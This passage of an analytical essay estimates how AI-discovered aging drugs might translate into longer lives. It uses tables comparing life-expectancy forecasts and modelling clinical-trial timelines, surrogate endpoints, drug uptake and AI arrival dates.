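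For the older paper *Life Expectancy in 2040*, Canudas-Romo, DuGoff and colleagues instead asked clinical specialists at Johns Hopkins about individual causes of death. This makes good use of what doctors know, but a treatment that slowed aging would reduce deaths from many causes at once, and no single specialist would be well placed to predict that.

The table compares the forecasts by showing how far death rates at every age would have to fall to produce each gain, calculated with the formula for cancer.

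| Forecast | Gain in life expectancy | Death rates needed, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 6 years | 59% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 16 years | 25% |
| Unutmaz | 50 years | 1.3% |
| Amodei, lifespan of 150 | 71 years | 0.2% |

Reducing death rates to a quarter would take enormous progress against heart disease, cancer and dementia, but doctors could conceivably achieve it one disease at a time. Reducing them to 1.3%, even among people of 90 and 100, would amount to stopping most of aging. The two most optimistic forecasts therefore depend on treatments for aging itself, which have the least human data.

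### From a strong candidate to longer lives

Suppose AI has just produced a candidate drug that works. The table estimates how long researchers would need to prove that it works in three cases. Every number is an assumption. The follow-up times in the first and third cases come from the earlier calculations for trials in 70-year-olds, with 14,000 and 2,800 participants respectively. The second case assumes two years of follow-up, to match the bone density measurement that the FDA accepted for osteoporosis.

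| Assumption | No valid surrogate | Valid surrogate | Large reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drug does | Slows aging by 20% | Slows aging by 20% | Makes people biologically ten years younger |
| Safety tests and small early trials | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Planning the main trial | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Recruitment | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Follow-up | 10 years | 2 years | 1 year |
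| Analysis and review | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| **Total** | **16 years** | **7 years** | **6 years** |

The two shorter totals are close to the seven to eight years that Amodei says a drug now typically spends in the regulatory pipeline. In all three cases, the early trials could produce encouraging evidence after about two years. A company could then truthfully announce that its drug had made people younger on an aging clock, up to 14 years before anyone proved that the drug extended life.

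The length of follow-up affects the date most. In the first case, if AI halved the time for every step except follow-up, the total would fall from 16 years to 13. If the drug slowed aging by 40% instead of 20%, follow-up would take about six and a half years, for a total of 12.5. Using a surrogate to cut follow-up to two years, with no other changes, would reduce the total to eight. Speeding up the other steps matters more once follow-up is short. In the reversal case, halving their time would cut the total from six years to three and a half.

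The second case assumes somebody has already validated the surrogate. If that work began on the same day as the drug's first tests, it could take up to six years without delaying the drug, because the trial would still be collecting its measurements. If it took 12 years, as it did for bone density, the drug would have to wait until year 13. If validating a surrogate first requires a long trial with a positive result, as Kritchevsky and colleagues expect, the first successful aging drug would take the full 16 years and only later drugs would benefit from the surrogate.

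A rise in life expectancy would take longer still. Suppose half of all older people start taking the drug as soon as regulators approve it. If it reverses aging by ten years, their death rate falls to 42% of its previous level, the average death rate among all older people falls to 71%, and life expectancy soon rises by about four years. If the drug only slows aging by 20%, the death rate of those taking it is 84% of normal after ten years, and life expectancy has risen by about one year. These gains would come 26 years after the drug was discovered in the first case and 17 years after in the second.

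Half may be too high or too low. Amodei argues that medical advances have an unusually good record of reaching people once they exist, while many of the panel's forecasters expected people with higher incomes to get most of the benefits.

The date when aging is defeated depends even more on when powerful AI arrives than on the length of follow-up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts predicted when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050. Amodei expects powerful AI by about 2028. Moving the start from 2028 to 2050 delays everything by 22 years, more than twice the difference between the slowest and fastest cases in the table. But finding a good drug doesn't require AI that outperforms lawyers and accountants,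 so a strong candidate could appear long before 2050.

Many older people won't want to wait for proof. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, compares today's middle-aged people to an elf who oversleeps and misses the last ship to the Undying Lands by minutes. Someone who is 75 when the candidate drug appears would be 91 by the end of the slowest case. If the early results looked good, taking it after two years could be a reasonable gamble for that person, though a much worse one for a healthy 50-year-old. But if many people made that choice, the trial would struggle to find volunteers willing to risk ten years on a placebo, and proof would take longer.
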